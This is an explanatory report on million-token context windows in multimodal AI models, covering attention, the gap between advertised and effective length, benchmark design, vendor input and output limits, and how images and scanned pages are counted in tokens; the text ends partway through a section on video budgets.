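# Million-token context windows in multimodal AI models

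## What is a context window, and what does it mean to use one?

A context window is the largest number of tokens that an AI model can handle in one request. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, such as a short piece of text or a small patch of an image. Most leading models of late 2026 are multimodal, meaning they take images, and sometimes audio or video, as well as text, and their makers commonly state a window of about a million tokens. That figure limits how much material a user can give the model at once. Researchers have to measure how well the model works with that much material, and the results vary by task.

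### Tokens and attention

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word, per token. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives an estimate of 60 to 80 English words per 100 tokens, so a million tokens is roughly 600,000 to 800,000 words, or several long novels. These conversions are loose because tokenizers differ, and the same page can have different token counts in two models. *Needle Threading* (2024), a study of retrieval from very long texts, therefore gives usable lengths in characters.

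The model then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that it learned in training. One fixed vector per word is not enough, as an example in teaching slides from Vassar College (2025) shows. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired," "it" refers to the chicken. If "tired" is changed to "wide," "it" refers to the road. An operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, so that the vector depends on the surrounding text.

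From each token's vector the model computes three more: a query, a key and a value. In lecture slides from the University of Washington, the query stands for the information that the current token needs, the key summarises what a token offers, and the value carries the information itself. To update token i, the model multiplies its query by the key of each token j, which gives a relevance score, and converts the scores into weights:

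αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors. The result for token i is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. A model that generates text runs these sums only over the token itself and the tokens before it, so in the chicken sentence the model cannot settle what "it" means until it reaches "tired". Many layers repeat the operation, each with several sets of weights side by side. The sum takes no account of word order, so the model also needs a position encoding, a method of representing where each token stands in the input.

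Attention weights always add up to 1, however long the input, which is one reason long inputs are hard to use. Suppose a single token holds the needed fact, and its relevance score exceeds that of each of the N − 1 other tokens by a margin m. Its weight is then eᵐ / (eᵐ + N − 1). To get half of the total weight, it needs a margin of ln(N − 1), which is about 6.9 for a thousand tokens and 13.8 for a million. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect softmax crowding. It argues that usable length grows more slowly than the stated window, both because of this effect and because models get little training at very late positions. This is a reason to expect a gap, but it does not determine the size of the gap for any given model, which has many layers in which to sharpen its scores.

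### Pictures in the same sequence

In the usual design of a multimodal model, a separate neural network called the image encoder divides a picture into a grid of small patches and turns each patch into a vector. Attention inside the encoder lets each patch's vector reflect the rest of the picture. A small network then converts these vectors to the length the language model uses for text, often merging neighbouring patches. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens, and each represents part of an image or video frame. They are not in the model's vocabulary, but the language model processes them like any other token. They appear in the sequence where the user placed the picture, between any surrounding text, and attention covers the whole sequence. If a user asks for the total on a scanned invoice, the model compares queries from the question with the keys of the invoice's visual tokens,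 as it would with the keys of typed text.

Images take up space in the context window, and how much depends on the model and the image's size (Google counts a small image as 258 tokens). They can also cause errors unrelated to length, because the language model can't recover small print that the encoder has blurred. If a model gives a wrong answer about page 400 of a scanned file, the cause may be the 399 pages before it, or the model may be unable to read that page.

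### What fills the window

OpenAI defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens in a single request, counting input, output and reasoning tokens. Reasoning tokens are text that a model produces while working out its answer, which the user may never see. Anthropic's developer page *Context windows* compares the window to "working memory", as opposed to the large body of data the model learned from. Instructions, earlier messages, images, documents, tool descriptions and the answer all count towards it. Each request is processed separately, so in a long conversation the history takes up space in the window again at every turn.

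The advertised, or nominal, length is the context window that a maker states for a model. It is usually more than a user can supply as input. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and the remaining 128,000 are for output.

### Accepting, finding, combining, holding quality

When a developer says a model "supports" a million tokens, the claim could mean any of four things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

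In the least demanding sense, using a context window means that the service accepts the input. If the input alone is larger than the window, Anthropic's service returns an error. According to OpenAI's reference, as quoted in a post titled *Conversations API* on the company's developer forum, an over-long request fails by default, but under another setting the service drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. The user then gets an answer and no error, even though the model never received the dropped items. For an open model, whose weights anyone can download and run, memory can also limit the window. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, could not at first start a mid-sized open model with a 32,000-token window on his hardware, because the software had enough memory for only about 12,200 tokens. After he let the software use a larger share of memory,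 the model ran with a 30,000-token window.

A more demanding use of a context window is finding an item in it. The usual check, a needle test, hides one or more items among filler, called the haystack, in a long input and asks the model to find them. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from the chipmaker Nvidia, hid sentences of the form "the special magic number for X is 12345" in essays. The 17 models it tested were nearly perfect on the simplest version, but almost all of them did much worse on the harder tasks as the input grew.

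Some of those harder tasks require the model to combine many parts of the input. In variable tracking, statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 lie scattered through filler, and the model must name every variable that ends up with the value 12345. In common-words extraction it must work out which words occur most often in a long list. Verma ran tasks of these kinds on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with 30 trials at each length:

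| Input length (tokens) | Find four needles | Most common words | Six-step tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| 16,000 | 30 | 29 | 9 |
| 28,000 | 30 | 27 | 10 |

With so few trials, the drop from 29 to 27 may be chance, but the drop from 30 to 9 is not. Someone who ran only the needle test would have concluded that the model handled 28,000 tokens well.

Multimodal models struggle to combine information from images even when the context contains little irrelevant material. *CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of maps, financial reports, scientific figures and web pages, separates finding evidence from applying new facts and from learning a new rule from the material. Irrelevant content was deliberately kept low so that the test would not become a search. The best of six multimodal models scored only 0.28 overall, and the model that was best at finding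 evidence was not the best at applying it. Wei, Li and colleagues conclude that "accepting multimodal input is not sufficient for reliable context use".

The last achievement is keeping quality on a long input close to quality on a short one. A model that finds the needle 99 percent of the time in 5,000 tokens but 80 percent of the time in a million has lost a good deal of accuracy as the input grew. In the tests by Hsieh and colleagues, GPT-4's average over 13 tasks fell from 96.6 percent at 4,000 tokens to 81.2 percent at 128,000, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 96.7 to 94.4. Both models are long out of date, and current ones do far better, but Anthropic still warns developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect it calls "context rot".

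### Effective length

The effective length of a model is the longest input at which it still reaches a stated score on a stated task. If S(L) is the average score on a task at input length L, and τ is the lowest acceptable score, then

effective length = the largest L for which S(L) ≥ τ.

*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) defined "effective context size" as the number of recent tokens a model needed to predict the next word almost as well as it did with the whole text. For the recurrent networks of the time, that was about 200 tokens. Definitions based on a threshold for correct answers became common later, once windows were long enough to hold whole documents.

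Researchers can only test some lengths, so Verma recommends reporting effective length as a range. With a threshold of 85 percent, Qwen3-8B's effective length on six-step tracking is between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens. The larger Qwen3 models made no errors at any length up to 28,000 tokens, where the test stopped, so their effective length is at least 28,000. Scores can also dip and recover as the input grows, so a careful tester counts a length only if the model also passes at every shorter length tested.

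A model's effective context length depends heavily on the score threshold used to define it. Hsieh and colleagues set theirs at 85.6 percent, the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, at 4,000 tokens. Under this threshold, a version of Llama 3 with a claimed window of a million tokens had an effective length of 16,000. It scored 85.4 percent at 32,000, so a threshold a quarter of a point lower would have doubled its effective length. LWM, which also had a claimed window of a million tokens, fell below the threshold even at 4,000, which reflects its general ability more than its handling of length. *Needle Threading* used a threshold of 75 percent accuracy, and most models there also fell far short of their advertised limits.

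An invented example shows how far apart two effective lengths of one model can lie. Imagine a model with an advertised length of a million tokens and a folder of emails and scanned invoices, which a tester makes longer by adding more of the same. One task is to find the invoice that carries a given order number. The other is to name the supplier that received the most money in total, which means reading every invoice and adding up. All the scores below are made up:

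| Input length (tokens) | Find one invoice (%) | Name the top supplier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99 | 94 |
| 60,000 | 98 | 91 |
| 200,000 | 97 | 78 |
| 800,000 | 92 | 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 86 | 41 |

For the same million-token window, the effective length at a 90 percent threshold is 800,000 tokens for finding an invoice and 60,000 for naming the top supplier. At 95 percent, the lengths are 200,000 and less than 10,000. At 75 percent, they are the full million and 200,000. A buyer who knows only the advertised length, or only the result of a needle test, cannot guess the effective length for naming the top supplier.

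### What a fair test needs

A falling score is evidence about length only if the test rules out other causes, and a steady score can mislead as well.

Testers should ask the same question with a short input and a long one. *Self-Taught Agentic Long Context Understanding* (2025) used questions that required facts from more than one passage, and padded the passages with irrelevant text to lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B dropped sharply well before the input reached its 128,000-token limit. Since the questions and the evidence stayed the same, the added text must have caused the drop. With scanned pages, the short version also shows whether the model can read the page at all.

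Asking a model the same question with no input shows how often it can answer from memory or by guessing. Hsieh and colleagues found that as they added distracting paragraphs, the question-answering scores of one open model, Yi-34B, fell towards its score with no documents. Such a score can look like partial success when the model is getting almost nothing from the input. For questions about pictures, the equivalent test is to leave out the images. Wei and colleagues removed questions that a model could probably answer from extracted text or a generic caption.

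A test must spread its items across all positions, since models often use evidence in the middle of a long input less well than evidence near the ends. Verma's first needle test did not spread them evenly. His model recalled every needle in 25 percent of trials with four needles and in 85 percent with eight, although eight should be harder. The program that placed the needles had put more of the eight near the end of the text. He discarded the result and fixed the positions. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that *RULER* gives one figure for each length and does not break it down by position.

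Finally, the material should be something the model has not memorised. Random numbers and made-up word lists work well. Even then, a small Mistral model tested by Hsieh and colleagues answered the common-words task with "the", "an" and "a", which are frequent in English generally, instead of counting the words in its list. Synthetic material is also less realistic, and Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether their tasks predict performance on real documents. Wei and colleagues instead built some of their questions from recent medical papers and financial reports.

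A model also needs room in the context window for its answer. When Verma limited Qwen3-8B to 256 tokens of output on school mathematics problems, the model scored 51.55 percent. With a limit of 1,024 tokens and no other change, it scored 93.18 percent. Because input and output share one window, an input that nearly fills it can impose the same limit, and a model that has run out of space will look like one that failed to follow a long text.

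## How long are the windows that companies advertise?

At the end of 2026, the leading closed models have advertised context windows of nearly the same length. Anthropic advertises one million tokens, Google 1,048,576 (two to the twentieth power) and OpenAI 1,050,000, a difference of at most five percent. The amount a user can actually send still differs considerably, because each company sets its own limits on answers, images and total traffic, and because an app may offer a shorter window than the developer API.

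### The current figures

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same context window and output limit for all four current Claude models, from Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, to Haiku 5.5, its cheapest. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), a directory entry based on OpenAI's model pages, gives it the same limits as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google sells alongside Gemini 4 Argon, come from AI Toolbox, a third-party guide. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* covers an older model but lists its media limits. The window lengths for the two open models, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, come from Epoch AI, a research group that took them from the comparison site Artificial Analysis. A dash marks a limit that these sources do not give.

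| Model | Type | Date | Advertised length (tokens) | Maximum input | Maximum output | Media accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | closed | released 9 Nov. 2026 | 1,000,000 | shares the window with output | 128,000 | text, images |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | closed | current in Nov. 2026 | 1,000,000 | shares the window with output | 128,000 | text, images |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | closed | released 17 Nov. 2026 | 1,050,000 | 922,000 | 128,000 | text, images |
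| Gemini 4 Carbon | closed | checked 28 Oct. 2026 | 1,048,576 | shares the window with output | 65,536 by default | — |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | released March 2025 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 65,535 by default | text, code, images, audio, video |
| Llama 4 Maverick | open | released 5 April 2025 | 1,000,000 | — | — | text, images |
| Llama 4 Scout | open | released 5 April 2025 | 10,000,000 | — | — | text, images |

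Meta advertises a ten-million-token window for Llama 4 Scout, far longer than that of any closed model in the table. Meta reached that length by extending a model it had trained on much shorter inputs. A company's cheap models no longer have shorter windows than its expensive ones. Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic sells for sorting and labelling text in bulk, accepts as many tokens as Fable 5.2.

### Room for reasoning and the answer

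OpenAI's maximum input leaves room for the longest possible answer, whereas Anthropic states only the total window size. Anthropic's models from the 4.5 generation onward accept a request even if the input and the requested answer would together exceed the window, and they stop writing when the window is full. A user can therefore send 990,000 tokens to Fable 5.2, but that leaves only 10,000 for reasoning and answer combined. Keeping the full 128,000 available limits the input to 872,000. With room left for the longest answer, OpenAI's window holds 50,000 more tokens of input than Anthropic's, the same as the gap between the advertised figures.

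It is less clear whether Google's figures include output. Google Cloud gives 1,048,576 tokens as the maximum *input* of Gemini 2.5 Pro and lists the output limit separately, which suggests that the answer does not reduce the space for input. AI Toolbox describes the same number for Gemini 4 Carbon as covering input and output together. If that is right, an answer of the default maximum length leaves 983,040 tokens for input. The difference is only about six percent, but it matters to developers who plan to fill the window.

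Users of the strongest models cannot save space by switching reasoning off. Reasoning is always on in Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and according to TrustList, OpenAI's service rejects any request to GPT-6.2 Astra that sets the reasoning effort to none. On Opus models from 4.5 on and Sonnet models from 4.6 on, Anthropic also keeps the reasoning from earlier turns by default, and it counts towards the window like any other input. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning in each of 60 turns, that reasoning takes up 300,000 tokens of the window. Anthropic automatically removes earlier reasoning on older Opus and Sonnet models, so moving to a newer model can leave less room for the user's documents in a long conversation, even though the advertised window has grown.

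The output limit matters for tasks whose result is as long as their input, such as translation. A limit of 128,000 tokens is about 96,000 English words, and it also covers the model's reasoning. A model can read several novels in one request, but translating a million tokens would take at least eight responses at that limit, or sixteen at Gemini's default limit.

### Caps on images, files and traffic

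Requests have several limits besides the context window, and users who send images often reach one of those first. Anthropic allows at most 600 images or PDF pages in a request to a model with a million-token window. Those 600 images would fill the window only if they averaged about 1,667 tokens each, so a request with smaller images reaches the image limit first. Anthropic also warns that large files may exceed its request size limit before they reach the token limit.

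Anthropic raised the image cap from 100 to 600 with the announcement *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, but left it at 100 for models with a 200,000-token window.

Google's caps are higher, but users can still reach them before the window is full. Google Cloud limits a prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3,000 images and 500 megabytes. Google counts a small image as 258 tokens, so the window has space for about 4,060 of them. The 3,000 allowed would take up 774,000 tokens and leave about a quarter of the window empty.

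What a user can do with a million tokens also depends on which media the model accepts. Gemini 2.5 Pro takes audio and video directly, but GPT-6.2 Astra and the Claude models do not, so their users have to cut a video into still frames and send those as images. At one frame a second, Anthropic's cap of 600 images covers ten minutes of video. A longer window would not raise that cap, which applies however few tokens each frame uses.

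Companies also limit the number of tokens a customer can send per minute. On the lowest listed tier for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI allows 5,000 requests a minute but only a million tokens, so a customer can send about one request a minute with the maximum input of 922,000 tokens. The highest listed tier allows 40 million tokens a minute.

### Apps and hosts

The window a company advertises for a model is usually the one developers get through its programming interface. The same model may have a smaller window in a chat app, and in 2026 people publicly complained about this in Google's Gemini app.

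Google advertises a window of up to a million tokens to subscribers on its Pro and Ultra plans, which it says is enough for 1,500 pages of text or 30,000 lines of code. *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* (Simons, 2026) reported on 4 June that some subscribers were not getting the full window. One user on X said that the app could take in a very large file with the first message, but that its memory of the conversation then shrank to about 16,000 tokens, or 25 to 30 messages. After that, the user said, it forgot earlier instructions and code. Reddit users had raised the issue the month before, and some noted that AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, did provide the full window.

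Android Authority, the site that published the article, asked Google about the discrepancy and had received no answer when the article appeared.

The 16,000 figure is one user's estimate, and Simons describes no controlled test behind it. A model can also ignore an old instruction that is still in its window, which looks the same to the user as losing it. But the same models apparently worked with the full window in AI Studio, which suggests that the app rather than the model is the cause. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces, including its own, can manage the window on a "first in, first out" basis, dropping the oldest messages to make room for new ones. That would produce the same symptoms, but the complaints don't show whether the Gemini app drops messages this way, summarises them, or does something else.

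A user could easily test this by putting a random number in the first message, holding a conversation of known length and then asking for the number. If the app fails at 20,000 tokens and the same conversation succeeds in AI Studio, the problem is in the app.

Google's page count is reasonable for plain text. Epoch AI assumes 250 to 500 words a page and four tokens for every three words, which makes a million tokens 1,500 to 3,000 pages. For code, Epoch AI assumes ten tokens a line, which would give 100,000 lines, while Google advertises 30,000. If anything, Google understates how much text fits into a million tokens. The complaint is that the app does not provide the million tokens.

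Anthropic has been more open about such differences. An older version of its developer documentation listed a standard window of 200,000 tokens, 500,000 in the Enterprise version of its claude.ai app and a million, as a beta feature, for organisations in the top usage tier or with special arrangements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 thus had three different windows, depending on who was using it and where. The app and developer interface do not always have different windows, though. A vendor's guide, *Claude Context Window*, listed Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a million tokens both for developers and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

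Other companies also sell access to many models, which they run on their own computers. For closed models, these hosts tend to match the maker's figure. ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists a window of 1.05 million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft's Azure. Anyone may download the weights of an open model, so each host chooses its own limit. Hosts have a financial reason to choose a low one, because the computer has to hold the keys and values of every token in memory while the model works on a request, and memory used for one customer's long request is not available to others. Memory also limited Verma's tests on a single machine. Anyone who wants Llama 4 Scout for its ten million tokens should therefore check the host's limit, which may be lower than Meta's figure.

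### From Gemini 1.5 to a common million

In mid-2023 the longest windows held tens of thousands of tokens. According to Epoch AI's data on 123 models, OpenAI offered a version of GPT-4 with 32,000 tokens in June 2023, and Anthropic offered 100,000 with Claude 2 in July and 200,000 with Claude 2.1 in November. In May 2024 Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash with a million tokens and Gemini 1.5 Pro with two million, ten times as many as Claude 3 Opus had at the time.

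Competitors took about two years to catch up, and their progress was uneven. OpenAI reached a million tokens with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, but eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 'Garlic' with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding* reported that GPT-5.2, its main model at the end of that year, had only 400,000. OpenAI returned to a million in the first half of 2026 with GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to 9to5Mac. Anthropic began its million-token beta in August 2025, judging by the date in the code that developers had to add to their requests, and charged more for requests above 200,000 tokens. It later dropped both the beta restriction and the surcharge, beginning with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Google reduced its window from two million tokens in Gemini 2.0 Pro, in February 2025, to one million in Gemini 2.5 Pro a month later, and Gemini 4 Carbon also has one million.

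Only four models in Epoch AI's list had a window of more than a million tokens: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Pro, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and Llama 4 Scout. All four accept images. Qwen Turbo, a text-only model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a window of exactly a million tokens. Long windows were rarer among open models that read images. Only the two Llama 4 models had them, while Gemma 3, Pixtral and Mistral Small 3.1 all had windows of about 130,000 tokens.

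Epoch AI estimated that the longest windows had grown about thirtyfold a year since mid-2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of tenfold to fiftyfold. Its researchers took every model whose window was among the ten longest on the day of its release, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window length against release date. The data end in June 2025, and the trend has not continued. Even at tenfold a year, a million tokens in June 2025 would have become more than 30 million by December 2026, but the leading closed models are still at about one million.

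The slowdown was already visible in Epoch AI's own data. The longest window grew about sixtyfold between June 2023 and May 2024, from GPT-4's 32,000 tokens to Gemini 1.5 Pro's two million. It grew fivefold over the next eleven months, entirely because of Llama 4 Scout.

### How much of the window models could use

Epoch AI also used two tests to estimate an effective length for each model, the input length at which it would score 80 percent. In Fiction.liveBench, models answer questions about stories. In MRCR, they retrieve a particular passage from a long conversation that also contains similar passages. Epoch AI used the easiest MRCR setting, with only one similar passage as a distractor. For each model and test, the researchers fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length and found the length where the line crosses 80 percent. They then averaged the two results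 for each model. When a model had taken only one test, they estimated the other result from the relation between the two, which is fairly loose (R² = 0.37).

By this measure the best models improved much faster than the windows grew. Epoch AI put the rise at more than 250-fold in nine months. Comparing only the best model at each end of the period gives a smaller rise of about 128-fold, from some 6,900 tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024 to 877,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. The annual rate is very uncertain, with a best estimate of 3,000-fold and a 90 percent interval from 200-fold to 20,000-fold.

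All the models in Epoch AI's list are now out of date, but they show how little the advertised length revealed about the length a model could use:

| Model and release | Advertised length (tokens) | Estimated length at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, September 2024 | 2,000,000 | 6,900 |
| o1, December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,600 |
| Llama 4 Scout, April 2025 | 10,000,000 | 460 |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | 1,000,000 | 2,400 |
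| o3, April 2025 | 200,000 | 126,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | 1,000,000 | 25,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 1,000,000 | 877,000 |

OpenAI released o3 and GPT-4.1 in the same month. o3 had a fifth of GPT-4.1's window, but its estimated length at 80 percent accuracy was about fifty times as long. Llama 4 Scout had the longest window in the list and one of the shortest effective lengths. Its low figure mostly reflects general ability, as LWM's did in the tests by Hsieh and colleagues, and does not mean that Scout broke down after 460 tokens. Still, a buyer who chose by advertised length would have chosen badly for these tasks.

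The individual estimates are also unstable. Epoch AI lists two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same version date, 25 March 2025, but one has an 80 percent length of 122,500 tokens and the other 13,600. The 877,000 for the June version needs even more caution, because the longest input in Fiction.liveBench is 192,000 tokens. If that test contributed no more than 192,000 to the average, MRCR must have contributed more than 1.5 million, which exceeds the model's window. At least one of the two tests' figures must therefore come from extending the fitted line beyond the inputs tested. Epoch AI calls its extrapolations for the few best models somewhat less reliable.

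The choice of test matters more than any of this. Epoch AI used MRCR with one distractor, but the test also has a harder setting with seven. On that setting, the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on the list, scored above 80 percent only with inputs of 8,000 tokens. Both tests use only text, so the rapid growth Epoch AI found may not hold for images or video.

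## How much of the window do images, pages and video take up?

At default settings, a scanned A4 page takes between 560 and 2,835 tokens in the leading closed models, depending on the model and how the user sends the page. A 12-megapixel phone photo takes between 1,120 and 14,100. An hour of video with sound takes about 342,000 tokens in Gemini 4. Token counts for text differ much less between makers, because their tokenizers split English into pieces of similar size, whereas each maker chooses how finely to divide an image.

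### From pixels to tokens

If an image exceeds the maker's limit on side length or tokens, the service usually shrinks it first, keeping its proportions. The image encoder then cuts the image into patches. In many recent open models, each patch is 16 pixels on a side, so a 1024 by 1024 image gives 64 rows of 64 patches, or 4,096 in all.

If the language model received all 4,096, one modest picture would take as much room as 3,000 words. Most models therefore merge each block of two by two neighbouring patches, by joining their four vectors end to end and converting the result into one. The picture now occupies 1,024 tokens, and each token covers 32 by 32 pixels. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MMLongEmbed*, a test of models that turn long documents into vectors for searching, use this as their standard count:

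visual tokens = ⌈height / 32⌉ × ⌈width / 32⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, so a partly filled square uses as many tokens as a full one. An image 1,025 pixels wide and 1,024 high needs 33 columns instead of 32 and uses 1,056 tokens.

Slightly older open models start from 14-pixel patches, so each merged token covers 28 by 28 pixels. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) counted tokens this way in *MMLONGBENCH*, a test of models that read images and text together, and found that a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 500 images from their classification tasks. That is roughly 260 tokens per image, or a picture of about 450 by 450 pixels. Moving from 14-pixel to 16-pixel patches cuts the token count of the same picture by about 23 percent.

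Another method divides a large image into tiles and counts a fixed number of tokens for each. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI first shrinks the image to fit a 2,048-pixel square, then shrinks it again if the shorter side still exceeds 768 pixels. It counts 170 tokens for each 512-pixel square tile needed to cover the resized image, plus a fixed 85. A 4000 by 3000 photo is resized to 1024 by 768, which takes four tiles and 765 tokens. An A4 page scanned at 150 dots per inch, 1240 by 1754 pixels, is resized to 768 by 1086, which takes six tiles and 1,105 tokens. The page has less than a fifth of the photo's pixels but uses more tokens because its long side extends 62 pixels into a third row of tiles.

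Google also used tiles. Under its older rule, an image up to 384 pixels on each side takes 258 tokens, and a larger image takes 258 tokens for each 768-pixel tile. Gemini 3 and 4 use a different rule.

### Four makers' counting rules

OpenAI's image guide covers GPT-6 Astra but does not yet list GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra divides an image into 32-pixel patches and counts 1.2 tokens per patch, rounding the total up. OpenAI's *Image cost calculator* gives 1,229 tokens for a 1024 by 1024 image, which has 1,024 patches. A "detail" setting controls resizing. By default, the service keeps an image at its original size unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels, and it rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 patches. The "high" setting shrinks an image to at most 2,500 patches, and "low" shrinks it to fit a 512-pixel square.

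OpenAI presents the 1.2 multiplier as part of its billing calculation, and the number of tokens billed may differ from the number of vectors a model processes. GPT-4o mini bills 5,667 tokens for an image tile that GPT-4o bills as 170, about 33 times as many. This difference seems more likely to reflect pricing than a much more detailed view of the image. If GPT-6 Astra's input limit applies to patches before the multiplication, a fifth more images would fit than the figures below suggest.

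According to Anthropic's *Vision*, Claude models use one token for each block of 28 by 28 pixels, with no multiplier. For Claude 4.7 and later, the service shrinks any image whose longer side exceeds 2,576 pixels or that would take more than 4,784 tokens. For older models, the limits are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* includes a short program that finds the largest size within both limits. For a 4000 by 3000 photo under the newer limits, that size is 2212 by 1659 pixels, which is 79 columns by 60 rows of blocks, or 4,740 tokens.

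Google instead gives each image a token budget that does not depend on its size in pixels. Google's *Media resolution* lists approximate maximums for Gemini 3 and 4 of 280 tokens per image on the low setting, 560 on medium, 1,120 on high (the default) and 2,240 on ultra high. A PDF page gets up to about 560 tokens by default.

The documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models lists four Qwen3.5 models as open source, the largest being Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Alibaba Cloud's *Visual understanding models* gives an image's token count as height times width divided by 32 × 32, plus 2, and most of the models accept up to 16 million pixels per image. Apart from the two extra tokens, this formula is the open-model one without the rounding.

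The table applies these rules to a square image, a 12-megapixel photo and the scanned page. The Qwen row counts partly filled squares as whole ones and assumes the images are not shrunk.

| Model and setting | 1024 × 1024 image | 4000 × 3000 photo | A4 page, 1240 × 1754 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 1,229 | 14,100 | 2,574 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1,229 | just under 3,000 | 2,574 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 308 | 231 | 231 |
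| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,369 | 4,740 | 2,835 |
| Gemini 4, default, sent as an image | 1,120 | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| Gemini 4, default, sent as a PDF | n/a | n/a | 560 |
| Qwen, full size | 1,026 | 11,752 | 2,147 |

For the square image, the default token counts differ by about a third. For the photo, GPT-6 Astra by default uses more than twelve times as many tokens as Gemini. Caps explain most of this, since patch sizes alone would produce only modest differences.

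Defaults also change between versions. In GPT-5.4, the automatic setting behaves like "high", so the photo uses at most 3,000 tokens. In GPT-6 Astra, the same photo uses 14,100 tokens if the developer doesn't choose a setting. The names of the settings don't reliably indicate token use either. In GPT-5.4, "low" allows up to 6,144 patches and can use more tokens than "high".

### A budget for scanned pages

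The number of pages that fit is the window divided by the tokens per page. At 150 dots per inch, an A4 page needs 39 columns and 55 rows under the open-model formula, which makes 2,145 tokens. A window of 1,048,576 tokens then holds 488 pages, with no room left for a question or an answer. Scanning resolution changes this figure a great deal, because doubling it roughly quadruples the number of tokens:

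| Scan (dots per inch) | Pixels | Tokens per page | Pages in 1,048,576 tokens | Height of a small letter in 10-point type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 620 × 877 | 560 | 1,872 | about 5 pixels |
| 100 | 827 × 1169 | 962 | 1,089 | about 7 pixels |
| 150 | 1240 × 1754 | 2,145 | 488 | about 10 pixels |
| 200 | 1654 × 2339 | 3,848 | 272 | about 14 pixels |
| 300 | 2480 × 3508 | 8,580 | 122 | about 21 pixels |

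The number of 150-dot pages that fit depends on each maker's rules and limits. GPT-6 Astra can take 358 pages within its maximum input of 922,000 tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 can take 352, or 307 if the user leaves room for the longest possible answer. By token count alone, Gemini 4 can take 936 pages as images or 1,872 as PDF pages. Alibaba Cloud's *Text Generation and Visual Understanding* lists the open Qwen3.5 models with a window of 256,000 tokens, enough for about 119 pages, although the company's newer hosted models have a million.

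At 300 dots per inch, a common office scanning resolution, each page takes up 10,296 tokens in GPT-6 Astra at its default setting, so only 89 pages fit. Claude shrinks the same page to about 1623 by 2296 pixels and uses 4,756 tokens, so 210 pages fit. At 100 dots per inch, a page takes only 1,260 tokens in Claude and about 790 would fit, but Claude accepts at most 600 images. Gemini's token count per page does not change with scanning resolution. At 600 dots per inch, a page needs 34,100 patches, and GPT-6 Astra rejects it at the default setting.

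### The same page as text

At three-quarters of a word per token, a 500-word page takes about 670 tokens as text. Under the open-model formula, an image of that page takes about three times as many tokens, and an image of a 250-word page takes more than six times as many as its text. A window of 1,048,576 tokens holds about 1,570 of the 500-word pages as text, but only 488 as images. Text and image would take the same number of tokens only if the page held about 1,600 words, roughly as many as a dense newspaper page.

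In Gemini, by contrast, a page can take fewer tokens as an image than as text. A scanned 500-word page in a PDF takes 560 tokens by default, while its text would take about 670. Some compression methods exploit this difference. A PDF made in a word processor also contains the text itself, and Google adds the text's tokens to the image tokens when a developer sets the resolution to low, medium or high. At the medium setting, a 500-word page then takes about 1,230 tokens, and about 850 pages fit in the window.

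Software that extracts text from a scan can misread words, and the model then has no picture to check them against. Extraction also discards the shapes of charts, the positions of stamps and signatures, and often the columns of a table. This loss hardly matters for a contract in plain paragraphs, but in a folder of invoices or engineering drawings, the pictures may hold most of what the user needs. A compromise is to send every page as text and add pictures only of the pages with figures. If 50 pages out of 500 need pictures at 2,145 tokens each, the folder takes up about 442,000 tokens, compared with 1.07 million if every page is sent as a picture.

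### A budget for video

For a silent video, the number of hours that fit depends on three quantities:

hours = window / (3600 × frames per second × tokens per frame)

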